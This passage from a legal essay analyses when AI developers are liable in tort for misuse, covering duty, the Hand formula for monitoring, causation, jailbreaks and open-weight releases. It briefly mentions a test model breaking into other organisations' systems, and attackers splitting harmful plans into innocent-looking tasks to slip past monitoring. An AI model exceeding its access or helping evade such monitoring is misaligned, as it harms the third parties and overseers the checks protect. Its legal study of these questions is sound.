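The Restatement also gives judges some room to stop such claims early. Comment h to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, covers ordinary business activity that others may abuse. An eye-catching roadside display will distract some drivers, and a few customers of any car dealer or gun shop will do harm with what they buy. The comment calls it "troublesome" to send every such claim to a jury, and recommends that a judge first consider, as a matter of public policy, whether the business owes a duty. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences.

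Some AI misuse closely resembles the car dealer's case. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that sends emails so efficiently that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. It would be strange to hold the developer liable merely for offering a good programming tutor. At the other extreme, the Supreme Court of Florida held in 2008 that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that can break into critical infrastructure by itself is arguably closer to the anthrax. Judges could therefore recognise a duty for some of a model's abilities and not for others, which would suit a general-purpose system better than a single ruling covering all AI.

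Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early, so that fear of litigation does not keep useful abilities off the market, but rejects the view of some in the industry that developers should never be liable for misuse. Gun precedents are also divided. Some courts have shielded manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society, and states have differed on liability for mass shootings. Both sides have respectable arguments under existing doctrine, and the outcome may depend on which state the victim sues in.

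Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, could also block some claims. It protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers AI output, because the system generates the output itself.

English and Canadian courts start from the principle in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) that people must take reasonable care not to injure those whom their acts foreseeably affect, but they are more cautious about imposing liability for crimes by third parties. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that there is generally no duty to protect someone from a third party, with exceptions for defendants who control the wrongdoer or have assumed responsibility for the victim. In *Rankin's Garage* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a garage that had left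 a car unlocked with the keys inside. Two teenagers stole it and crashed, and one suffered a serious brain injury. The court found no duty, because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable but not that dangerous driving by the thief was. A developer that had predicted a particular kind of attack in its own safety reports would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

### Controlling or warning a dangerous person

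Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill a neighbour, and the chatbot gives him no help. The provider has not added to the danger, so the general duty of care does not apply. The neighbour's family would have to show that the provider had a duty to control the user or to warn someone.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He later killed her. According to H2O's *The Psychiatrist's Failure to Warn the Murder Victim*, the therapists did not confine him, and the police learned of the danger, but nobody tried to warn Tarasoff or those close to her. The court allowed her parents to sue the therapists for failing to take reasonable care to protect her. It also ruled that confidentiality gives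 way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others.

Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* explains that a defendant has to control or warn about another person only if it has a special relationship with that person or with the potential victim, so knowing about a danger is not enough to create the duty. The therapists had such a relationship with their patient, Poddar. PastPaperHero's *Tarasoff v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* notes that the claim that the campus police should have warned Tarasoff failed because they had no such relationship, although they had briefly detained Poddar before letting him go.

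The Third Restatement lists four special relationships with a dangerous person: parents with dependent children, custodians with people in their custody, employers with certain employees, and mental-health professionals with patients. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include software companies and their users. A victim's lawyer could argue that a provider resembles a mental-health professional if it reads flagged conversations, judges how serious they are and can cut off access. The provider would answer that it treats nobody, knows most users only as accounts and cannot confine anyone. It could close the account, but the user would still be free to act and might turn to another model.

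A company can also take on a duty by its own conduct. Victims could argue that OpenAI did so with its published policy of notifying the police about credible threats. They would normally have to show that the company's undertaking increased the danger or that someone relied on it, and a stranger who has never read the policy would struggle to show either.

If the chatbot did help the user plan the killing, the family could argue that the provider had contributed to the danger, and would not need to show a special relationship. The outcome may therefore depend largely on what the model answered. The family would have a weaker claim under English law in either case. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by the mother of a child murdered by a psychiatric patient, because the hospital could not have identified the child as a potential victim beforehand.

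### How much monitoring is reasonable

Once there is a duty, the victim has to show that the developer took too little care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in the probability.

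Suppose monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $5 million to $1 million, and because that $4 million reduction exceeds the cost, the developer owes the monitoring. Now suppose a second team of reviewers would cost another $1 million and cut the chance only from 1% to 0.5%. The developer does not owe this extra review, because it would prevent just $500,000 of expected harm. A victim therefore has to identify a particular precaution that was worth taking, since showing that more monitoring was possible is not enough.

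The burden includes the developer's own costs and the losses to legitimate users when monitoring exposes private conversations or locks security professionals out of their accounts. In the example, the developer would no longer have a duty to do this monitoring if those users' losses exceeded $2 million.

Monitoring has less benefit if attackers can switch to other models. If half the attackers it stops succeed through another provider, it prevents only $2 million of harm, which exactly equals its cost. But that result assumes that the other provider does not monitor. Suppose two identical providers each face the risk above, and half the attackers stopped at one would succeed at the other if it had no monitoring. If the second provider does monitor, it stops four in five of these attackers, the same share as among its own.

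| Who monitors | Total cost | Expected harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10m | – |
| One provider | $2m | $8m | $2m |
| Both providers | $4m | $2.8m | $7.2m |

*Original calculation. Attackers try at most two providers.*

If a court considers each provider alone and assumes that the other will do nothing, both can say that monitoring is barely worth its cost. But if both monitor, they prevent $7.2 million of harm for $4 million. Hand dealt with a related problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. He held the owners responsible even though most tugs had no radio, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to providers who defend their lack of monitoring by saying that the other doesn't monitor either.

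Real cases rarely have such neat figures, and juries seldom do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted". The formula is more useful for showing what the two sides will argue about: how often attacks succeed, how many the monitoring would stop, how much it would burden innocent users and where the attackers would go instead.

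### Proving that better care would have helped

The victim must then show that better care would have prevented the injury. Showing that the model was involved is not enough. This test comes from section 26 of the Restatement, and *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) sets it out for defence lawyers.

In the first version of the example, monitoring would have stopped four out of every five attacks that succeeded without it. A victim could therefore show an 80% chance that monitoring would have prevented the injury, which is above the 50% needed. If half of the attackers it stopped would have succeeded through another provider, the chance falls to 40% and the claim fails. However, a court might disregard what the attacker would have done elsewhere, since otherwise two careless providers could each avoid liability by blaming the other.

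A precaution can also be worth taking and still make too little difference for a victim to prove causation. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and cuts the chance of the $100 million harm from 5% to 3%. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, so omitting it is negligent. But it would have stopped only two attacks in five, so under a strict causation test, no victim could show that it would probably have saved them.

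Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the test in such situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full compensation even though a search might well have failed. Courts tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, which would help victims suing a developer that had no monitoring at all.

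Sometimes the victim cannot show which model the attacker used. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. If the attacker used a hosted model, the provider's logs can show it, but a private copy of an open-weight model may leave no record that the victim can obtain. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release model weights openly, which is the riskier choice. Negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a court would be more likely to find that a developer failed to take reasonable care if it released the weights without good reason.

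### When a crime ends the developer's responsibility

Older courts often held only the last wrongdoer liable, because they treated that person's act as a superseding cause. Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the court instead asks whether the harm was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless.

Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. The train's engineer has plenty of time to stop but deliberately hits the car and kills its driver. The carmaker is not liable for the death because it was not reasonably foreseeable. The engineer's malice makes no difference in itself, since the carmaker would also not be liable if a sinkhole had suddenly swallowed the car, which was not reasonably foreseeable either.

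This test is unfavourable to a developer with poor safeguards. Developers need safeguards mainly because people will try to misuse the model, so weak safeguards are careless because a jailbreak could lead to a crime. Under a similar rule in an older Restatement, a criminal act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent.

The defence also gets weaker as attacks become routine. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend of letting misuse cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and they note that many AI companies publicly acknowledge the risk of serious misuse. Anthropic has gone further and doubted that anyone can prevent every jailbreak. A developer that publishes such a statement would struggle to argue that the next jailbreak was unforeseeable. New wording in the attack would not help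 the developer much, because, as Choi explains, the exact manner of injury matters little if its general nature was foreseeable. The developer has a better argument if the kind of harm was new, or if someone else had retrained the model so that it behaved very differently.

Judges can still use foreseeability to reach a result they prefer. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. In England, even a foreseeable crime may be too remote for the defendant to be liable. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's workmen broke a water main and damaged a house, which then stood empty until squatters wrecked it. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable for the squatters' damage.

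Basing liability on what developers could foresee may also discourage them from looking for risks. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot intuitively predict how an AI system will behave, while the developers who could find out by testing have little incentive to do so. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer's testing records can help victims prove causation and can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct is especially bad. Monitoring records can presumably do the same. The law partly addresses this problem by also holding developers responsible for what they should have known. But a victim may find it harder to prove what a company would have discovered than to produce an email showing that it knew.

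### Bypassed safeguards and the missing standard

Qi and colleagues contrast a company that installed no safeguards with one that followed best practice but whose users bypassed its safeguards with an attack. The first company could be liable for the resulting harm. Citing 2023 work by Peter Henderson and colleagues, they suggest that the attack might break the causal link between the second company and the harm.

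They also think a developer could shift liability away by pointing out that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" for the operational security of AI, meaning the protection of a system in use. A developer cannot easily combine this defence with the claim that it followed best practice.

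The first defence may also be unnecessary. A developer that took reasonable care was not negligent, so it wins before the court considers superseding cause. Superseding cause matters only if the developer was careless, and in that case having followed best practice in other respects helps it little. Whether a safeguard was good enough is therefore mainly a question of breach.

Later writing gives courts more guidance, though in September 2024 Choi still found the early AI standards vague. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged in its own risk framework a lack of consensus on how to measure the qualities it recommended. But Choi saw reasons to expect agreement, since only a few companies build leading models and they use similar methods. Courts also need not wait for a complete standard. In ordinary cybersecurity, the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for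 Internet Security have begun listing the worst practices, and Choi recommends doing the same for AI. Agreeing that a developer should not ignore repeated reports of a working jailbreak is much easier than agreeing on the best possible filter.

By 2026, Ramakrishnan was suggesting that reasonable care might require monitoring. In one example, a user obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by persuading the model that they are needed for defence. Even if the model acted as a careful person would have, given what it was told, the developer could still be liable for failing to set up reasonable monitoring that would have revealed the user's intentions. Even without a written standard, courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence.

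### If the model is a product

Product liability would let a victim argue that the model itself was defective, but it is uncertain whether a model is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one when it allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Rulings on other software conflict. In 2023, a federal judge in California accepted that some design features of social media platforms could be products, while a state judge there ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

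Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. One proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan doubts that the category fits, because a manufacturing defect is normally a flaw in one item, while a model's bad behaviour affects every copy.

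Victims would benefit from one of California's tests for defective design if courts accepted that models are products. Under that test, once the victim has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. But another common test is based on what consumers expect, which can disadvantage bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, when a criminal jailbreaks a model, the victim's expectations about its safety do not count, and the criminal has no complaint about it.

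Product liability also fits monitoring poorly. A human reviewer's failure to act on an alert does not make the model defective. The same may be true of a failure in a separate AI system that the developer uses to monitor its models and has never sold. Ramakrishnan observes that a negligence claim covers all these failures without requiring anyone to decide which belong to the product. Negligence also covers stolen models and probably non-commercial open-weight releases, which product liability generally would not, because it applies only to commercial sale or distribution.

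Makers can also argue that someone misused or altered their product. They need not design against misuse they could not reasonably foresee, but they may have to allow for foreseeable misuse. A jailbreak is misuse rather than alteration because it leaves the model unchanged, and developers now have good reason to expect it.

A developer may have a stronger defence when someone trains the safeguards out of an open-weight model, because that alters the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was injured by a moulding machine after the employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though the manufacturer knew the customer had altered machines in this way. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

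The developer of an open-weight model would rely on *Robinson*. The victim could answer that the buyer in that case had to cut through the machine's gate, while removing a model's refusals takes modest effort, so the model's safeguard was poorly designed from the start. Ramakrishnan finds liability much less clear when someone else has removed the safeguards, and worries that allowing such claims could make open release unaffordable.

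### Duties after the sale

In many states, a manufacturer's responsibility does not end with the sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement's volume on products, a seller must issue a later warning if a reasonable seller would do so. Four things count in favour of a warning:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the danger.
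- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

This is narrower than a duty to monitor. Courts have traditionally required makers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and watching for new risks, but they seldom require as much of other sellers. A duty to recall a product is rarer still, and under the Restatement it usually arises only if the government orders a recall or the seller starts one and handles it carelessly. Canadian law is firmer about warnings. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a breast implant case, the Supreme Court of Canada described the manufacturer's duty to warn of newly discovered dangers as continuing.

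A post-sale duty does not fit a hosted model well, because the developer never stops supplying it. A company that learns of a dangerous jailbreak on Monday and still answers requests on Tuesday is choosing again to provide the model in its current state. The victim of an attack on Tuesday can bring an ordinary negligence claim about that choice, without relying on the special rules for products already sold.

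Warnings are most useful against prompt injection, where the user is the victim. A developer that discovers hostile instructions hidden in web pages can tell its customers to switch off browsing until it has a fix. Warnings are much less useful when the user is the attacker, because the developer usually cannot identify the future victims of a scam or a worm, and warning the criminal is pointless. For an open-weight model, a public notice may be the only option, and it would alert attackers as well as honest users to the weakness.

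## Proposed liability rules for attacks on models in use

Legal scholars have proposed several rules that would change who pays when an attacker misuses a model. A hypothetical case helps show how they differ. An attacker probes a hosted model for two weeks. The model refuses hundreds of requests, and the developer logs the refusals, but nobody reads them. Then a jailbreak works, and the attacker uses the model's help to sabotage a town's water plant. People who have never used the model fall seriously ill, and the attacker has no money to compensate them.

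This developer was careless, but a careful one might have reviewed its logs every day and still missed the attack, because the attacker spread the requests over dozens of accounts. Much of the disagreement between the proposals concerns the careful developer.

This section uses the same invented figures as the earlier example of the Hand formula, in which reviewing the logs costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million attack from 5% to 1%. Hardly anyone has measured how AI developers respond to liability, so the arguments for and against each rule are mostly predictions about incentives.

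### No liability for misuse

Some people in the industry think the developer should pay nothing in either version of the case. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the underlying models. The people who fell ill would then bear the loss. The developer might still review its logs to protect its reputation, but liability would give it no reason to spend the $2 million.

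Ramakrishnan calls this position "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but does not say exactly how far liability for misuse should extend.

A federal law could also remove liability indirectly. In 2025, members of Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, supported it because differing state liability rules might stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The law professor Gabriel Weil opposed it, warning in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that it could replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

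### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Weil wants developers to pay compensation even when they have been careful. The law already requires this for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at serious risk even when people take care. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Someone hit by rubble from the blasting, or whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's tiger, can claim compensation however careful the other person was.

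In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for AI and wider use of punitive damages. In the same year, Renee Henson argued for applying the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI that causes catastrophic harm. Weil's rule would make the developer pay for the attack on the water plant whether or not it had been careful, while Henson's would do so only if the harm was large enough to count as catastrophic.

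Both strict liability and negligence give the developer a reason to read its logs. Without review, it expects to pay $5 million a year under either rule, assuming victims can prove their case. With review, it expects to pay $2 million under negligence and $3 million under strict liability. The extra $1 million is the expected harm from attacks that get past the reviewers. Victims bear that harm under negligence, but strict liability makes the developer pay for it, so the developer has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require and to consider whether to offer the model at all.

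Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests making the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from either. In this case they would collect from the provider, because the attacker has no money. Porcaro wrote the paper after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into several other organisations' systems, and argues that advanced AI will remain somewhat risky whatever precautions companies take. Under the proposal, judges and juries would no longer need to interpret current research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

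Existing doctrine may not extend that far. Porcaro notes that it has traditionally covered risks of physical injury and property damage, so it might not protect victims of scams and data theft. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that only sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than the result of improper use. Victims could reply that the developer of a hosted model does more than sell it, because the model runs on the developer's computers throughout the attack.

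They would have more trouble with the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous. In April 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If dangerous abilities become widespread, the doctrine could stop applying to them just as more people gain access. A statute could remove this obstacle.

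A legislature or court would still have to decide which model abilities the rule covers. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ mainly in how much risk they create, so drawing the line would require weighing risks, which negligence law already does openly.

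### Harm too large to pay for

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The table shows the developer's options.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
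| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

*Ramakrishnan's figures for cost and risk; the last two columns are original calculations.*

The comprehensive programme would be best for the public, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer, because a disaster can cost the company no more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives here, since a company that takes more care has a better chance of avoiding liability altogether. Its lawyers can then tell its executives that following best practice might save the company from bankruptcy.

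The figures only partly support this argument. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million and face no liability, which is cheaper than the basic programme. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million, while a developer with no programme expects to lose $100 million. If the court demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one and accept the risk of being sued. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability only when the required precautions are affordable compared with what the company could lose.

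Weil's proposal for punitive damages addresses the same problem. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP podcast interview, 2024) describes it as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. After a smaller incident, the developer would pay extra for the larger one it had risked.

For example, suppose that for every hundred attacks like the one on the water plant, the same kind of weakness leads to one $200 billion disaster. A developer worth $5 billion could not pay $195 billion of that. Spreading the shortfall over the hundred smaller attacks would add $1.95 billion to the damages for each. The developer could pay that once or twice, so it would have a strong reason to prevent even the smaller attacks. But if there were only twenty smaller attacks for each disaster, the extra damages would be $9.75 billion, and the first attack would bankrupt the company.

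The approach works only if near misses are much more common than disasters, and courts would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has not happened. It would also change the purpose of punitive damages, which a careful developer would rarely have to pay today.

### Why Ramakrishnan defends negligence

Under negligence, the careless developer would probably have to pay damages for the attack on the water plant if the court recognised a duty of care and the victims proved causation, but the careful developer would not. Ramakrishnan argues that this is usually the better result, because strict liability would discourage developers from offering abilities that benefit the public.

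Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer of the coding tutor described earlier would owe compensation if a novice used its lessons to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, even though the logs would contain only ordinary programming lessons. The only sure way to avoid this liability would be to make the tutor teach less. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever someone used information about safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves might train its model to withhold that information from everyone.

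Suppose the tutor earns the developer $0.5 million a year and gives the public $3 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, while its students do $1 million of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Strict liability would make the tutor unprofitable, so the developer would withdraw it, even though it does more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for that harm and would keep the tutor available.

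If the public benefit is only $0.2 million, however, the tutor does more harm than good. Strict liability then leads the developer to withdraw it, while negligence may not. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English court held that a dangerous machine should be suppressed if its profits could not pay for the damage it caused. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets have lost valuable products this way, and cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits a liability shield with reviving the American vaccine market. That is evidence that liability can discourage useful products, but the argument depends on the size of the benefits that AI developers fail to capture, which nobody has measured.

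Weil responds that governments should subsidise the public benefits separately and make developers pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular abilities. A $3 million grant to the tutor's developer would not keep the tutor available, because the company could take the grant, withdraw the tutor and avoid its $0.5 million loss. The government would have to pay the company specifically for offering the tutor, and make similar judgements about a vast number of other uses. This objection to relying on subsidies for every ability is convincing, but a legislature could still subsidise a few clearly valuable uses, such as tools for finding software flaws.

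The other main argument is that misuse is hard to insure against, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that neither the developer nor its insurer can foresee how people will misuse it. Courts have had similar doubts about holding makers of sound parts liable for defective products that contain them. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the Supreme Court of California doubted that such a company could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" in every finished product. The argument is weaker for familiar kinds of misuse, such as malware. Insurers must also price the risk that a court will find a developer negligent.

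According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with harm that no known precaution would have prevented, because negligence concerns how carefully a company acts, not whether it should have acted at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot play there without creating a substantial risk.

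The careful developer could therefore still be liable if releasing such a dangerous model was unreasonable. But if the release was reasonable, the people who fell ill would bear a loss they did nothing to cause. Ramakrishnan focuses on incentives and the public benefit, and mostly sets aside what would be fair to them.

### Who has to prove what

A negligence rule gives developers good incentives only if victims can prove their cases. If victims of the careless developer win with probability s, the developer expects to pay $5 million × s a year. Reviewing the logs costs $2 million, so the developer saves money by reviewing them only if s is above 40%.

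Shifting the burden of proof would make victims' claims more likely to succeed. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be allowed to infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. One reason to shift the burden is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

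A malfunction could mean behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it, that breaks clear expectations of safety, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A jailbroken model arguably meets the third definition. But if an attacker splits a plan into many innocent-looking tasks, the model may do what its developer intended in each one. This rule would then not help the victims, who would have to show that the monitoring was careless.

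The European Commission took a different approach in its AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the directive would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care unless it showed otherwise.

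The case for shifting the burden of proof is strongest against closed developers, which keep both the model and the logs to themselves. In the water plant case, the developer could easily show how often its staff reviewed refused requests, while the victims might spend years trying to find out. But a presumption that applies only when a company withholds evidence would not affect a company that never kept any. A legislature could therefore extend the presumption to companies that failed to keep reasonable records.

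### A safe harbour for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models, giving them certainty in advance. The bodies would compete on matters such as cost and technical standards, with safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

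Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, argues that such standards might work better than lawsuits because juries decide what was reasonable only after someone has suffered harm, often years later and without technical expertise. By then the technology may have changed so much that the verdict gives developers little guidance. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, grants, though, that advocates of liability "have a point" when they say it could encourage developers to compete on safety.

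A certified developer that followed the rules would pay nothing for the attack on the water plant, and the victims could sue only the attacker, who has no money. The developer's incentive to monitor would depend almost entirely on the certification standard. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a governance system should encourage. The careless developer would have broken a standard that required companies to review repeated refusals, but it might be protected under one that only required them to keep logs, even though nobody had read them.

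Legislators would therefore need to decide whether a certificate protects a developer in every case or only when the developer followed the standard in that case. The second option would give developers a stronger reason to keep their monitoring working between inspections, but victims and developers would again have to argue in court about what the developer had done. Under either option, victims would receive no compensation if the developer had complied fully. A legislature could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, so that people who had no part in the arrangement would not bear the losses.

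### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Victims can use a developer's monitoring records against it, just as they can use its testing records. In the water plant case, the logs would show that the attacker used this model, that the warning signs were there for two weeks, and that nobody acted on them.

The next table adds this problem to the example, on the assumption that courts correctly judge whether a developer was careless. In this version, victims can trace every attack to the model if the developer keeps logs, but only 30% of attacks if it does not. If the developer publishes the weights, the yearly chance of an attack is 6%, and victims can trace 20% of attacks.

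| Developer's choice | Expected harm per year | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model and keep no logs | $5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Host the model and leave the logs unread | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Host the model and review the logs | $1m | $2m | $3m |
| Publish the weights | $6m | $1.2m, or $0 if release was reasonable | $1.2m |

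*Original calculation with invented figures. Costs cover log review and compensation.*

Keeping logs that nobody reads is the worst choice for the developer under both rules. The developer could save money by reading them, but it would save more by not keeping them. Strict liability strengthens this incentive not to keep logs, because a developer that reviews them still pays for the attacks it misses, and its records help victims prove their claims. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about safety testing. Even under strict liability, companies would worry about records that showed they were at fault, because these could lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

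Ball's safe harbour would not change the ranking of the developer's options in this example. Certification would cost the developer $2 million if it required log review, while keeping no logs would cost $1.5 million, even without legal protection. The proposal works better if uncertified developers face a serious risk of having to pay.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions is to charge extra damages when a developer causes harm and has not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose it. In the example, reviewing the logs would become the cheaper choice only if damages for a company without logs were more than 1.33 times the actual harm under negligence, or more than twice the harm under strict liability. Legislators would need to make an exception for companies that store little data to protect privacy but have another effective way to detect misuse.

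Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for executives if such a company causes a catastrophe. Another proposal would penalise a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable company had adopted. If one company reviewed its logs, its competitors could then face pressure to do the same, but companies could also become less willing to publicise new precautions that rivals might have to copy.

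In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. By 2026, as highly dangerous abilities were emerging, Ramakrishnan had concluded that changing liability rules probably could not overcome developers' incentive to avoid looking for risks. Ramakrishnan argued that developers should instead be legally required to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, and that independent bodies should have the power to check that they do.

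### A duty to know

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company should not be allowed to protect itself by staying ignorant, at least when it comes to its own users. Fiduciary duties apply to people such as trustees, who make decisions for others who rely on them and cannot easily protect themselves. Lange argues that a developer takes on similar duties when people use its AI assistant for months and come to rely on it.

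One of these is an obligation to know. Some harms build up so slowly that the user cannot see them, as when an assistant reinforces someone's delusions. The developer can detect the pattern by studying many conversations, so it does wrong if it chooses not to look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange limits the obligation to reasonable inquiry, but does not let the developer decide alone what is reasonable. If the developer says that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine its costs and systems and publish what they find.

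This argument does not directly help the people who fell ill in the water plant case, because Lange's duties protect users and the only user was the attacker. It might better fit an ordinary user who loses private files through prompt injection, although Lange concentrates on psychological harm. Lange also offers the duties as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits.

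For strangers, the negligence rule about what a developer should have known is a weaker version of the same idea, because it applies only if the failure to look caused an injury. A legislature could go further and require developers to look for threats to strangers too, with penalties even if nobody is hurt. Developers would then have no advantage in keeping no logs, provided inspectors could find out. But they would also have to watch users more closely for other people's benefit, and Lange acknowledges that even monitoring meant to protect users gives the developer more power over them.

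### The pull towards open release

Publishing the weights is the cheapest choice in the table under both negligence and strict liability, although it leads to the most harm. Ramakrishnan warned about this perverse incentive. Under negligence, a developer can benefit in court from showing that it chose a safer form of release, but strict liability removes that benefit. Even under negligence, the benefit has a limited effect on the developer's choice if most victims cannot trace the attack. In the example, damages for a careless open release would have to exceed 1.67 times the actual harm before the developer preferred to host the model and review its logs.

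But courts should not treat every open release as careless. Ramakrishnan expects that publishing a model with powerful hacking abilities may sometimes be right, because defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses and independent researchers could study its safety. Negligence law can take these benefits into account, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay for every attack that victims could trace to the model, even if the release prevented many more attacks than it made possible.

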